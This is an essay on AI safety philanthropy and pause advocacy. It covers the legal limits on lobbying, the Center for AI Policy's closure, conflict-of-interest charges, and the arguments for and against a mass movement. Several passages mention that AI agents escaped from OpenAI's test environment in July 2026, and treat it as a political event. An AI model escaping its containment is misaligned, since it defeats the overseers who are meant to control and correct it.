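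Private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company, face stricter rules than public charities. A foundation that lobbies, or earmarks a grant for lobbying, owes a 20 percent tax on the amount, and more if it fails to correct the mistake. But it may give unrestricted support to a public charity that lobbies, as long as they haven't agreed to use the grant for lobbying. It may also support a project that includes some lobbying, up to the cost of the project's other work. If a public education project costs $200,000, including $50,000 for lobbying, the foundation can safely give $150,000. A funder giving to a foreign organization, such as PauseAI's Dutch foundation, must either establish that the recipient is equivalent to an American public charity or supervise the spending and forbid the recipient to lobby with the grant.

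Becoming a 501(c)(4) removes the cap on lobbying, but a private foundation can't pay for that lobbying either. Donations to a 501(c)(4) aren't tax-deductible, so the group has to raise its money mainly from individuals giving their own money. A former employee of the Center for AI Policy, a 501(c)(4) that closed in 2025, estimated that foundations, donor-advised funds and corporate matching programs account for about 38 percent of American giving, and many of them can't support such groups at all. Even so, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, received substantial support through Open Philanthropy for both its charitable and its 501(c)(4) work.

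The law can therefore explain why foundations avoid paying for lobbying and why money for 501(c)(4) groups is scarce. It explains much less of the reluctance to support PauseAI US, a charity that devotes much of its effort to protests, flyers and training, which any foundation could fund. The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, has funded both PauseAI US and the Dutch body. A cautious foundation may still fear that its grantee will break the legal limits, but lawyers routinely handle that risk for environmental and civil rights groups.

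### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy took a conventional approach, talking to congressional staff instead of protesting, but it closed for lack of money. This suggests that protest was not funders' main objection, since they should otherwise have been more willing to support such a group.

It wanted a licensing system for the most powerful AI, with independent auditors, stronger hardware security, changes to liability law and emergency powers for the government. It also proposed smaller measures that had a better chance of passing, such as whistleblower protections. In two years its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional offices and eight briefings for over 150 staffers. Three offices accepted its edits to draft bills, and three sponsors quoted its endorsements in press releases. In an unusually candid account of the closure, the former employee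 wrote that nobody really knows how much difference this made. The group had been building relationships it expected to use later.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund supported the center more than once, but other large funders did not. In a rejection letter that the center's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, later published, Open Philanthropy praised the center's thinking on policy but doubted its "political aptitudes" and its lobbying record. It also referred to an "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) groups because of the tax treatment and "heightened sensitivities". In a passage relevant to protest groups, it listed work at which the center had shown some ability, including its early efforts to build grassroots support, and noted that an ordinary charity could do all of it. Open Philanthropy evidently knew that the tax rules did not prevent grassroots organizing.

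Longview told the center that it was doing good work but that there were more promising opportunities in AI policy than Longview's donors could fund. The Long-Term Future Fund sent a form letter. One of the fund's managers later told Green-Lowe that he thought the center was blurring the line between unreliable AI and AI that might kill everyone. He also worried that the center would give up the clarity of its message for influence, a complaint campaigners often make about lobbyists.

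The center had made serious mistakes. It hired too quickly, put people in unsuitable jobs, lacked technical expertise and then had to restructure. Its staff disagreed about direction, and two members of the founding team left early, including co-founder Thomas Larsen, who left in the spring of 2024, less than a year after the center started. According to Green-Lowe, Larsen had found political change harder than he expected, thought the center too weak to succeed in the time he believed was left, and wanted to use different skills. Green-Lowe thinks funders read far too much into his departure. But donors have little besides the founders to judge a new organization by, and a cautious donor would reasonably ask why one of them had left.

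The former employee began writing in the belief that funders broadly opposed advocacy. After several people who knew the funding world blamed the center's own shortcomings, the employee concluded instead that most funders would pay for advocacy but set standards few groups could meet. These funders worried that weak advocates would waste busy officials' time, make AI a partisan issue or help pass a bad law. Another critic claims to have seen Open Philanthropy try to restrain people it considered too inexperienced from explaining AI risk to policymakers, though less so in recent years. That account is anonymous and hard to check, but it fits the doubts about aptitude in the rejection letter.

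Green-Lowe's broader explanation is that grantmakers don't know how to judge this kind of work. He counted three researchers for every advocate in American AI governance, and the former employee thought five to one was more realistic. He also found four academic-style thinkers for every political advocate among the staff who make AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He found nobody among them who had worked as a grantmaker at a traditional foundation. He argues that people with research backgrounds find it easier to recognize good research and are friendlier with those who produce it.

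His other complaint is about how funders choose grants. Before he worked on AI, Green-Lowe spent five years at HomeBase, an organization that ran competitions for homelessness grants in about 30 counties. Applicants knew in advance how many points they could earn for each result. For example, a rehousing program could get up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had promised and up to 3 for enrolling its clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored whatever the organizers couldn't measure. He wanted AI safety funders to write down similar criteria and weights, but to be able to overrule the total if they explained why.

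Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund score each application from −5 to +5, and the fund pays if the average is above a threshold. That threshold was between 2.0 and 2.5 and later rose to 2.9. Each score is a manager's overall impression, so applicants can't learn from it what to improve. Open Philanthropy published criteria, including track record, strategic judgment and cost-effectiveness, but said it applied them "holistically". Green-Lowe could match only about half of these criteria to anything in his rejection letter.

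Green-Lowe has an obvious interest in this dispute, and homelessness is a favorable example for him. A rehousing program helps people every month, so its funder can see within a year whether it works. A group that wants a law passed may fail for ten years and then succeed within a week, and a funder could not have used scores to predict when. One grantmaker told Green-Lowe that advocates would start chasing points, for instance by arranging useless meetings with junior staffers. Green-Lowe answered that a funder could also score the quality of meetings. That is true, but it brings back the personal judgment he wanted to limit.

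Written criteria might not help protest groups either. The former employee complained that funders already favor applicants with immediate, concrete results, and a protest movement has fewer of those than a lobbying group. But a funder that had to define success for a campaign in writing would have to say whether any campaign could qualify.

The center's closure doesn't show which cause was responsible, because a badly run organization and a biased funder would have produced the same outcome. But it suggests that an objection to protest isn't the whole explanation. Americans for Responsible Innovation got large grants when the center could not. It had hired people with considerable experience of conventional policymaking and worked on a wider range of AI issues, including present harms. The funders seem to have been willing to pay for political work by people whose political judgment they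 already trusted. PauseAI US would have had trouble meeting that standard even if it had never held a protest, since Elmore herself described its organizing director as young when she hired him.

### The conflict-of-interest charge

Elmore's explanation is less charitable. In a forum comment on her fundraising, she wrote that Open Philanthropy had given her the runaround because "they want Anthropic to win". She offered no document or conversation showing that this was its motive, but the financial and family ties behind her suspicion are real.

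A halt to frontier training would probably cost Moskovitz, Holden Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn money. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and led it for years, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, whose brother is its chief executive. He left Open Philanthropy in 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, and has since joined Anthropic, where, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*, he works on the company's policy for handling dangerous AI. Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main donor, invested early in both DeepMind and Anthropic. He has summarized his policy as roughly "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety".

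Karnofsky wrote in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that he would pause AI development if it were all up to him, and that he expected the policies he advocated to lower the value of the shares he was exposed to, if they had any effect. His wife wasn't planning to sell her entire holding, partly because the shares carried important voting rights. His statement counts against the crudest form of the charge, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest, since a person can sincerely want a worldwide pause and still find reasons to think that each actual campaign for one is premature. He acknowledged the conflict and left readers to decide how much weight to give it.

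Moskovitz gives most of his money away, so greed is an unlikely motive. But he could want Anthropic to do well for other reasons, such as pride in a good investment or being able to give more. Transferring the shares to a charity wouldn't entirely remove these incentives, since the charity would have more to spend if Anthropic prospered.

Muehlhauser answered that Open Philanthropy's grantees often criticize AI companies. When some readers doubted this, he posted a selection of examples a colleague had collected. A few were by Vox journalists whom Open Philanthropy had never funded, and he corrected the mistake. The remaining examples show that a grantee could keep its funding while criticizing the companies, but not that it could do so while campaigning to stop Anthropic from training its next model.

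Some critics think funders hire people who already believe that a responsible company can build advanced AI safely, and that these people sincerely prefer projects compatible with that belief. These critics don't claim that anyone is protecting an investment. One employee of MATS, the training program that Open Philanthropy helped to start, pointed out that many of its graduates go to work at Anthropic, and argued that most safety projects help Anthropic more than its competitors. Other forum users named grants that seemed to be exceptions, and the MATS employee disputed several of them. But funding that benefits Anthropic is weak evidence that funders want to benefit it, because a company that employs many safety researchers will gain from almost any money spent on training them.

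Tallinn's record fits poorly with the theory that the shares determine which groups get funded. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute and signed its 2023 letter calling for a pause, and the fund he finances has given money to PauseAI, PauseAI US and the Center for AI Policy. The PauseAI groups received small sums, but Open Philanthropy is not known to have given them anything. Elmore has said that Tallinn lets others choose the grants because of his conflict of interest. Habryka, who helped build the fund, thinks Tallinn did so mostly for other reasons. Elmore also suspects that the people who choose the grants are more sympathetic to the industry than they realize.

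The Future of Life Institute, whose wealth came mostly from cryptocurrency, has been the most generous funder of pause campaigns. This fits the theory that investments in AI companies make funders reluctant, but the institute's beliefs could also explain its giving, since it had publicly demanded a pause before PauseAI existed. With so few funders, nobody can separate the effect of their investments from the effect of their beliefs.

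Internal documents would be the best evidence for the charge. A memo in which grantmakers weighed a campaign's likely effect on Anthropic would strongly support it, as would proof that someone with a stake in the company took part in a decision from which they should have recused themselves. A pattern of grants could also be evidence. If Coefficient Giving paid for aggressive campaigns against OpenAI and Meta but refused equally capable groups when they targeted Anthropic, a general dislike of protest or doubts about the applicants' skill could not easily explain the difference.

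A funder's support for Dario Amodei's proposal to pace AI development would be comparatively weak evidence that it is protecting Anthropic. A funder with that motive might back the proposal and refuse to pay for a pause campaign, but so might one that found his arguments convincing. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, its early investors will be able to sell them, and anyone testing the charge can check whether their grants change afterward.

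## The case against building a mass movement for AI safety

Large funders have not explained in public why they stay away from protest, but others have argued that they should stay away. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment who writes about the politics of AI, has made the fullest case. He published *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* in September 2025, shortly before Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares released *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on extinction risk for general readers. Leicht warned that the push for a popular movement was "quite likely to do more harm than good" and advised funders to avoid it.

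Leicht's argument is against a mass movement as a means. He also accepts a separate argument against the demand for a pause, which is that a pause would itself be dangerous. A person can accept either argument without the other.

### Demands that have to change

Leicht argues that nobody yet knows which rules would make advanced AI safe, and that the best candidates change as the technology does. A movement organized around stopping at the level of GPT-4, or around capping training runs at 10^25 calculations, would now be stuck with an unworkable demand. A small group of experts can quickly replace one proposal with another, but a movement's members have committed themselves to the old one, so a change can feel like betrayal and split the movement.

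An AI safety movement couldn't measure whether its victories had reduced the risk of extinction, whereas road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths on the roads. Some apparent victories might even be setbacks, such as when companies stop releasing their most advanced models and use them only internally.

Leicht's main example doesn't settle whether movements can change their demands. Britain's Leave campaign united very different people behind one demand, and he points out that UKIP, the party most associated with it, did badly after the referendum. But Nigel Farage, UKIP's former leader, later rebuilt much of that coalition in a new party, mainly around immigration. The Future of Life Institute has also changed its demand, from a six-month pause to a ban on superintelligence. The second statement has about four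 times as many signatures as the first, though signing a statement is much easier than belonging to a movement.

Pause campaigners can also answer that their central demand, to stop training until someone shows that the systems are safe, contains no number that could go out of date. That avoids the problem of thresholds, but it leaves a technical disagreement about what would count as showing safety.

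Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that many technical and policy people underestimate the public's ability to understand complex subjects. She thinks climate groups with very different tactics succeed together because they agree on the goal of slowing and reversing warming. People worried about AI would have to agree on a goal without anything as measurable as temperature, and Rogers isn't sure they could.

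### Capture by other grievances

Leicht doubts that arguments about losing control of AI can recruit enough people for a movement. Organizers would have to draw on fears about jobs, inequality and the environment, and on dislike of technology companies. These causes have more supporters and simpler demands, so the people behind them would come to set the movement's goals. Politicians could then satisfy the movement with a law that did little to prevent a catastrophe.

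There is decent evidence that extinction is a poor recruiting message. It came last among concerns about AI in every demographic group in a 2025 Seismic poll, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. A technology founder new to the field calls it the "least mobilising frame" in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. Jasmine Sun's *AI populism's warning shots* describes opponents who see AI as something billionaires are forcing on an unwilling public, and who don't much care whether it is useful.

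ControlAI, however, has won support by talking openly about extinction, though people had advised it to talk about "current issues" instead. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, reported that ControlAI had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and that 112 had backed its campaign on extinction risk, superintelligence and binding regulation. This support came from legislators, who can lend their names with little effort or risk, so it doesn't show that the same message would draw large crowds to a protest.

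The prediction of capture got an early test in March 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to ban building data centers. The ban would last until Congress passed laws to make AI "safe and effective", share its economic gains and keep it from raising electricity prices. Nat Purser, in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, called this a "progressive policy grab bag" and thought that tying so many problems to a single remedy made Congress less likely to solve any of them.

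Shakeel Hashim saw the bill as a sign that safety was "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI. In Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, he noted that Sanders had talked about extinction at length, while Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for problems such as deepfakes and electricity costs. But Hashim thought populism might be the only way to get extinction risk considered at all.

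Other evidence counts against capture. Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, published days after the bill, predicted that safety advocates would lose the details they cared about in any bargain, perhaps including a ban on chip exports. But the bill did ban chip exports to every country without comparable protections, including protections against existential risk. Leicht thought this ban was inadequate because the supply chain would move abroad over time. In September 2026, according to *AI 185 preference cascade*, Sanders and Representative Casar introduced an outright ban on superintelligence, which is much closer to what safety campaigners want than a ban on data centers. Sanders is evidently still interested in extinction risk, but other populists may not follow him.

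Leicht made the point more precisely in an August 2026 interview, ChinaTalk's *How AI becomes a political crisis*, after AI agents escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July. He argued that people who fear for their jobs want to stop companies from deploying AI everywhere, but have no particular reason to stop its development. Companies could obey a ban on deployment while building stronger models for their own use. He cited the July incident as an example of losing control over a model used internally, where rules for commercial products would do little good.

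Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, told Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI with or without safety advocates, and that organized constituencies will shape the result. If the advocates stay out, he expects their concerns to be left out too. He also doesn't think people have to choose between worries, and said that feeling the economic harms now "doesn’t mean that they don’t believe in Skynet."

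themayadecline (2026), who managed Zohran Mamdani's general election campaign in New York, goes further in *I was Zohran's campaign manager*, arguing that safety advocates and the labor movement have the same opponent because any rule that seriously reduces existential risk will also reduce the companies' profits. A shared opponent can be enough to block a policy, and Leicht himself credits a very mixed coalition with defeating a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. But the members of that coalition only had to oppose the moratorium, while a pause would require them to agree on the terms of a new law.

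*Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a pause advocate's reply, calls it odd to imagine safety advocates with enough power to make a pause popular but too little to influence its design. It argues that an anti-AI movement is coming anyway, so safety advocates should join it and try to steer it. Leicht answered in the comments that he also expected the movement to come, but feared that safety advocates would damage their own position by attaching themselves to a movement they couldn't steer precisely enough.

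Both sides may overestimate how easily economic grievances turn into a movement. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* tested, in several countries, competing political narratives about the economic effects of AI and automation. The narratives changed people's policy preferences in the expected directions but made them less likely to mobilize politically. If the result holds outside an experiment, fear for jobs could recruit fewer people than organizers hope, and the movement Leicht warns about would be harder to build.

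### Allies with mistaken beliefs

Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who began working on AI safety in 2021, told Transformer that an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would "be overwhelmed by passionate people" who badly misunderstood the situation. He gave the dispute over data center water use as an example.

Data centers can use a lot of water for cooling, and many local opponents object to them for that reason. The amount depends on the cooling system, and a data center that hardly affects the national total can still matter in a dry county, so Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Leicht for ChinaTalk, was too sweeping when he listed the water controversy among "fake concerns". But a campaigner who blames AI for a national water shortage is making a claim that opponents can easily rebut. Even a justified complaint about water leads to the wrong remedy for anyone worried about extinction,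 because the company can install a different cooling system, or build somewhere wetter, and train the same model.

*Tracking the Bipartisan Punching Bag* tracked 37 active moratoriums on data centers in April 2026, most of them for one year. Zoning was the most commonly cited reason, ahead of general community opposition and the impact on water and energy. None of these reasons concerns what advanced AI might do.

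Felix de Simone told Transformer that PauseAI US welcomes people with any concern about AI, provided they agree with its proposed solutions. This rule should screen out people who only want better cooling systems, but it wouldn't exclude someone who supports a pause because of a false figure. A campaign could test Nguyen's prediction by asking its members why they joined and what would satisfy them.

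### Public support that looks paid for

The public already supports AI regulation, and Leicht thinks an organized campaign could make this support less valuable. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strip a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a bill. He attributes the result largely to figures on the populist right, such as Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, who convinced senators that ordinary voters opposed the moratorium. The moratorium's supporters could have dismissed that opposition as astroturfing if AI safety donors had paid to organize it.

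Campaigners have told Leicht that votes count the same whoever inspired them. He replies that 5,000 activists matter to a politician because they suggest what many other people think, not because of their own votes. Activists recruited by a funder are much weaker evidence of that. PauseAI did campaign against the moratorium, but Leicht says its role was too small compared with Bannon's to discredit the rest of the campaign.

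People have since made this accusation anyway. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes how social media accounts accused people who warn about AI of running a "bought-and-paid-for influence campaign" after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Industry insiders and political groups helped spread the charge. Large funders had given protest groups very little by then, so their restraint did not prevent the accusation, though such a charge can do more damage when it is true.

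Leicht also fears the public would blame serious organizations for protesters they can't control. He accepts that radicals can help moderates when people see the two as clearly separate, but he thinks shared funders would make them look like one movement. Whether this happens is a question for research on protest.

He would rather see separate groups, each representing a particular constituency, and mentions Encode, which combined youth advocacy with legislation on child sexual abuse material. Artists could organize around copyright, and workers around jobs. A scandal in one group would do less harm to the others, and no group would have to hold together a general movement for AI safety.

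By April 2026 Leicht had gone further, arguing in *Seductive Salience* that politicians and technical experts should keep issues that need precise rules, including frontier safety, out of the public eye while they work out a compromise. He admitted that the democratic objection to this "keeps me up, too", but answered that elected representatives deserve a chance to act and that voters can judge their record afterward. He also warned AI companies that if they block every compromise, advocates will have good reason to turn to the public. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, thinks that point has already come. He told Transformer that safety advocates who refuse to start from popular concerns are "not getting anywhere."

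### Objections to a pause itself

An early objection came from AI researcher Nora Belrose, who argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that a pause would raise the risk of sudden jumps in AI's abilities. Researchers learn to make AI safe by testing each system and fixing its problems before the next one arrives. A sudden jump gives them much less time, and Belrose thought that almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI came from such jumps.

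A pause could cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities through what researchers call a compute overhang. If factories kept making chips while training stopped, a company could use the accumulated stock when the pause ended and go straight to a system that would otherwise have come after several smaller ones. The size of the overhang would depend on whether the pause also covered chips. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* considers this effect minor compared with the acceleration it expects when AI systems replace human researchers, which could happen without any pause.

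In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht argued that the present situation is unusually lucky because a chip shortage slows progress, several private companies compete at the frontier, and democracies control most of the supply chain. He feared that a pause would destroy this arrangement and lead to a worse one. A pause advocate replied that a pause would buy time to improve the situation, not replace it with a random one. Leicht conceded in the comments that he had not developed the point well, but he still expected a pause to ruin the current industry's finances and push developers toward other routes to advanced AI, including some chosen to avoid detection.

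Leicht thinks an American pause without a treaty is both the most likely kind of pause and the worst. He expects that legislators facing an election would pass the domestic part and promise to deal with the rest later. Chips, money and researchers would gradually move abroad, and a single country that refused to join could become the new center of development. The pause advocate expects the US national security establishment to resist a unilateral pause and push for an international one. Leicht thinks this assumes officials would be strong enough to delay a popular law for years, yet unwilling or unable to stop it, though neither he nor the advocate can point to a precedent in AI.

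Leicht told ChinaTalk that a pause limited to frontier training would hit one of the few fields where the United States is clearly ahead. China could use the time to build its own advanced chip industry, then resume the race without its main handicap. To prevent this, a treaty would also have to restrict Chinese industrial policy, and compliance would be extremely difficult to verify.

Dario Amodei, who wants to slow AI down, rejects a pause partly because of China. He also cites AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project accepts that China matters but draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks safety research needs many years, far longer than the American lead, so a purely domestic slowdown can't provide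 enough time. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and try hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing. China's response to an actual pause is much harder to predict than the length of the American lead, which analysts can estimate.

Leicht has moved somewhat closer to the advocates of slowing down. In August 2026 he told ChinaTalk that there could be a "good version" of a coordinated slowdown, in which companies shifted some computing power from training new models to running existing ones. He still considered an indefinite pause a terrible idea and didn't expect any government to pass a law that would crash the stock market. In September, three days after Amodei's call for pacing, he and a Carnegie colleague published *What Would Need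 to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer 2026), which discusses the practical requirements, starting with the problem that governments and most other institutions can't keep up with AI.

### Wanting a pause without endorsing PauseAI

Some people want a pause but decline to endorse PauseAI because of its standards of argument. They think a campaign should not overstate the evidence or use bad arguments, even for a policy they support. Many come from a research community that puts probabilities on its claims, and endorsing PauseAI would tie their reputations to its future statements.

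A careful position is hard to fit into a slogan. Lifland's plan, for example, depends on how China responds, and "Pause AI" leaves that out. Protesters outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 did make a conditional demand, asking chief executives to commit to a pause if everyone else did too. Transformer put attendance at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred, and argued that such hedged demands could rally only so many people. However, one small protest isn't enough evidence that the hedging reduced turnout.

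Funders who share this reservation have less reason than Leicht to refuse a grant, because they could pay for research staff, fact-checking or spokesperson training and see whether the arguments improved. Leicht expects even a well-informed campaign to lose control of the movement it starts, so these measures would not address that objection.

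## The case that binding rules need public pressure

Supporters of an outside strategy reply that AI companies will defeat binding rules unless voters demand them. Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes made the fullest version of this argument in PauseAI's mid-2026 appeal for money, and other writers have added to it. It has five premises:

1. Binding rules would cost AI companies a great deal, and the companies spend heavily to prevent them.
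2. Legislators act against such a powerful interest only when voters care.
3. Most voters already agree that AI needs more control, but they rank the issue low.
4. Organizing makes the issue matter more to them.
5. Lack of money is what holds organizing back.

If all five are true, a donor can make binding rules more likely by paying for organizers. The evidence gets weaker toward the end of the list.

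### What the industry spends

Leading the Future is the clearest sign that people in the industry will pay to prevent strict rules. It is a network of super PACs, US political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The network started in August 2025 and supports light regulation under a single national law that overrides state laws. According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in writer Molly White's online tracker, the network has raised $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million for or against candidates in 50 races.

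Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million. These four supplied about 93 percent of the money, so the network depends on a few donors about as heavily as PauseAI does. The totals leave out Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that keeps its donors secret and organizes what it presents as grassroots opposition to stricter regulation.

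In *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, Stan (2026) described the network's aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing lawmakers who push them. Its main target was Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act on AI safety and ran for Congress. The network spent $8.2 million against him in the Democratic primary, which he lost. That is more than 13 times what PauseAI says it has spent worldwide since 2023.

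But the industry is divided. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards and spent about $15 million supporting Bores. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. So the premise is true of a powerful part of the industry, and how much of the industry would fight a rule depends on the rule. A pause would get far less industry support than an audit requirement, since even Anthropic's chief executive opposes a pause.

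Political money also bought less than its donors hoped. Leading the Future copied its methods from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favored but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The AI networks were even more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future's largest spending in such a race supported Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline."

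That defeat may mean less than it appears to. Stan cites a *Fortune* tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either network lost, so party may have mattered more than AI. White argues that much of the crypto committees' influence comes from lawmakers' fear of them, and a legislator may avoid a fight with a committee even if it wins only half its hard races. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election, although its donors may be losing interest. The lead committee had raised nearly all its money by March 31, when its total was $75.5 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). In October, a Public First spokesman claimed that the network's "biggest backers are walking away", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). But he speaks for a rival, and a committee with tens of millions unspent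 had little reason to ask for more.

### Whether legislators wait for voters

Da Rui and Fournes imagine a member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing on AI risk, more or less believes it, and does nothing. Acting would mean fighting an industry that her government is courting, and none of her constituents has written to her about it. They say they met this problem at PauseAI's Brussels conference in February 2026, where one member of the Parliament, Saskia Bricmont, agreed with them but asked for more public support. A politician who says this may be giving her real reason or declining politely.

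Fournes, who used to work in finance, compares a politician's choice of cause to choosing a restaurant for a date. A crowded, mediocre place is safer than an empty one with excellent food, because if the meal is bad, the crowd shares the blame. A politician who takes up an unusual cause alone runs a similar risk. In Fournes's view, an organized constituency "fills the empty restaurant", so the politician is no longer alone.

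ControlAI's work in Canada is evidence that briefings can achieve something without a movement. *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (Ishual, 2026) describes how its author, working almost alone since July 2025, personally briefed more than 135 Canadian lawmakers. More than 40 now publicly support ControlAI's statement on AI risk, about three for every ten he briefed. That is an impressive result for one lobbyist, and it shows that legislators will take a public position before many voters ask them to. But signing a statement is much easier than voting for a law that a rich industry opposes, and da Rui and Fournes think winning that vote requires a constituency.

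They concede that governments have restricted human cloning without strong public pressure, but argue that companies and governments have far stronger incentives to continue with AI. That is reasonable, but it means that legislators don't always need voters' support to pass a rule. How much they need it depends on how much its opponents would lose. Patient lobbying might be enough to win whistleblower protections, while a halt to frontier training would almost certainly require a large part of the public to insist on it.

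President Trump is a harder case, since he has already dismissed calls for a slowdown. garrison (2026), in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, argues that "dramatically increasing" the salience of the issue is the most likely way to move him. As evidence, garrison cites Trump's retreats over tariffs and over what garrison calls the "Minneapolis occupation", both unpopular policies for which opponents attacked him fiercely. But those retreats only required Trump to stop doing something, while on AI he would have to start restraining an industry he has championed.

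Democrats are easier to influence. ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026) describes an effort, begun ten days after the midterms, to find ways to address voters' concerns about AI before the 2028 presidential election. Politicians seem to respond to voters' concerns when those concerns are visible.

### Agreement without urgency

Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, written for the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, writes that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but "it isn't yet extremely important to them." He thinks the public as a whole could have more influence than the AI companies, because politicians fear taking the blame for a disaster they had been warned about.

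Wiblin thinks stopping a race to superintelligence would require AI risk to be the country's top priority, or perhaps its second or third. If it were, he thinks the US government could stop the race with little difficulty. Only a few thousand experts know how to pursue superintelligence, and they need tens of billions of dollars' worth of machines. Those machines come from a handful of factories and sit in enormous buildings at known locations. If China refused to join a treaty, he would have the United States try technical briefings, then concessions, then threats, with sabotage as a last resort. Polls showing that voters think AI is moving too fast do not show that they would support sabotaging China's computers.

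The same caution applies to Holly Elmore's estimate that 70 to 80 percent of the public like the idea of a pause once somebody explains it. In a real campaign, opponents would also explain the case against it, including the risk of losing to China. Most people probably sympathize with pause campaigners, but campaigners can't yet count on them to support everything a pause would involve.

Voters do act on AI when it affects them directly. In the midterms, they rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, Stan reported. So the premise that voters rank AI low may hold for extinction risk but not for local data centers. It is also hard to tell from elections how many voters care about AI safety when both leading candidates say they care about it, as in the Bores race.

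### How organizing might raise salience

PauseAI trains organizers who then train others. Da Rui and Fournes base this method partly on research into how people join movements. In 1986 the sociologist Doug McAdam published a study of people who had applied to join Freedom Summer, the dangerous 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. All the applicants believed in the cause. Those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in having friends who were taking part and more organizing experience, rather than in how strongly they believed. PauseAI concludes that people who already worry about AI will act if someone they trust asks them to.

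This is good evidence about recruitment, but only indirect evidence about salience. A few thousand committed volunteers could join through their friends while millions of other voters still cared more about prices and health care, and the volunteers would then have to change those voters' priorities.

Wiblin expects that to happen largely through conversation. He asks worried people to tell their friends, post their views and contact their representatives, because people judge which opinions are sensible by listening to those they trust. PauseAI similarly argues that people who think their worry is unpopular keep it to themselves, so each person who speaks up makes it easier for the next. Wiblin believes bot accounts on X are making this silence worse by creating a false impression that most people oppose regulation, though he doesn't know who pays for them.

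So far PauseAI can report its activity more easily than its effects. Its first coordinated campaign, around India's AI summit in 2026, involved twelve national groups and sent thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries. The group's software lets a supporter send an email in less than a minute. Da Rui and Fournes argue that politicians pay more attention to the number of messages and the commitment behind them than to how they are written. But Wiblin says that representatives take "personal, effortful contact" seriously, and a one-minute email is not very personal or effortful. PauseAI's French chapter sent an estimated 1,000 or more emails in a campaign about jobs, and it would be useful to know whether any recipient changed position.

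Both Wiblin and PauseAI expect accidents to create much of the public pressure. PauseAI borrows an idea from the writers Mark and Paul Engler, who describe moments when a shock brings in far more people than a movement's usual members. PauseAI thinks only a movement that is already organized can turn such a moment into law. This makes the case for organizing more modest and more believable, because organizers don't have to make the issue important by themselves.

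The months after AI agents escaped from OpenAI's test in July 2026 came close to being such a moment but produced only a voluntary accord. The episode is consistent with both sides' views. PauseAI could say that the movement was too small to demand more, and a skeptic could say that an accident and a group of insiders had moved the debate further in three months than protesters had in three years.

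### Whether the shortage is money or demand

Gates writes that grassroots and communications work is arguably "the most underfunded area in AI safety given its urgency and potential". PauseAI says that about 200 people apply to volunteer every month and that newcomers arrive faster than the federation as a whole can absorb them, though some chapters have room. In a request for funding, Fournes wrote that he was more than 80 percent confident that ten times the resources would produce a large, effective movement in under two years.

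A skeptic can point to the small size of the crowds. PauseAI describes a march in London in February 2026 as the largest AI safety protest to date, and about 300 people took part. Some of them came because of AI's present harms, since PauseAI had organized the march with groups that work on those. Joining a march takes little effort. If most people are worried about AI and only 300 turn up in one of Europe's largest cities, perhaps they don't care enough to come. In that case, more money would pay for a bigger staff, but the crowds would stay about the same size. The midterms support this view, since neither network could change what voters wanted, despite spending tens of millions.

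Elmore has complained that effective altruists stayed away from her protests and then used the small turnouts to dismiss a pause. That may be true, but there are too few effective altruists to explain why so few other people came.

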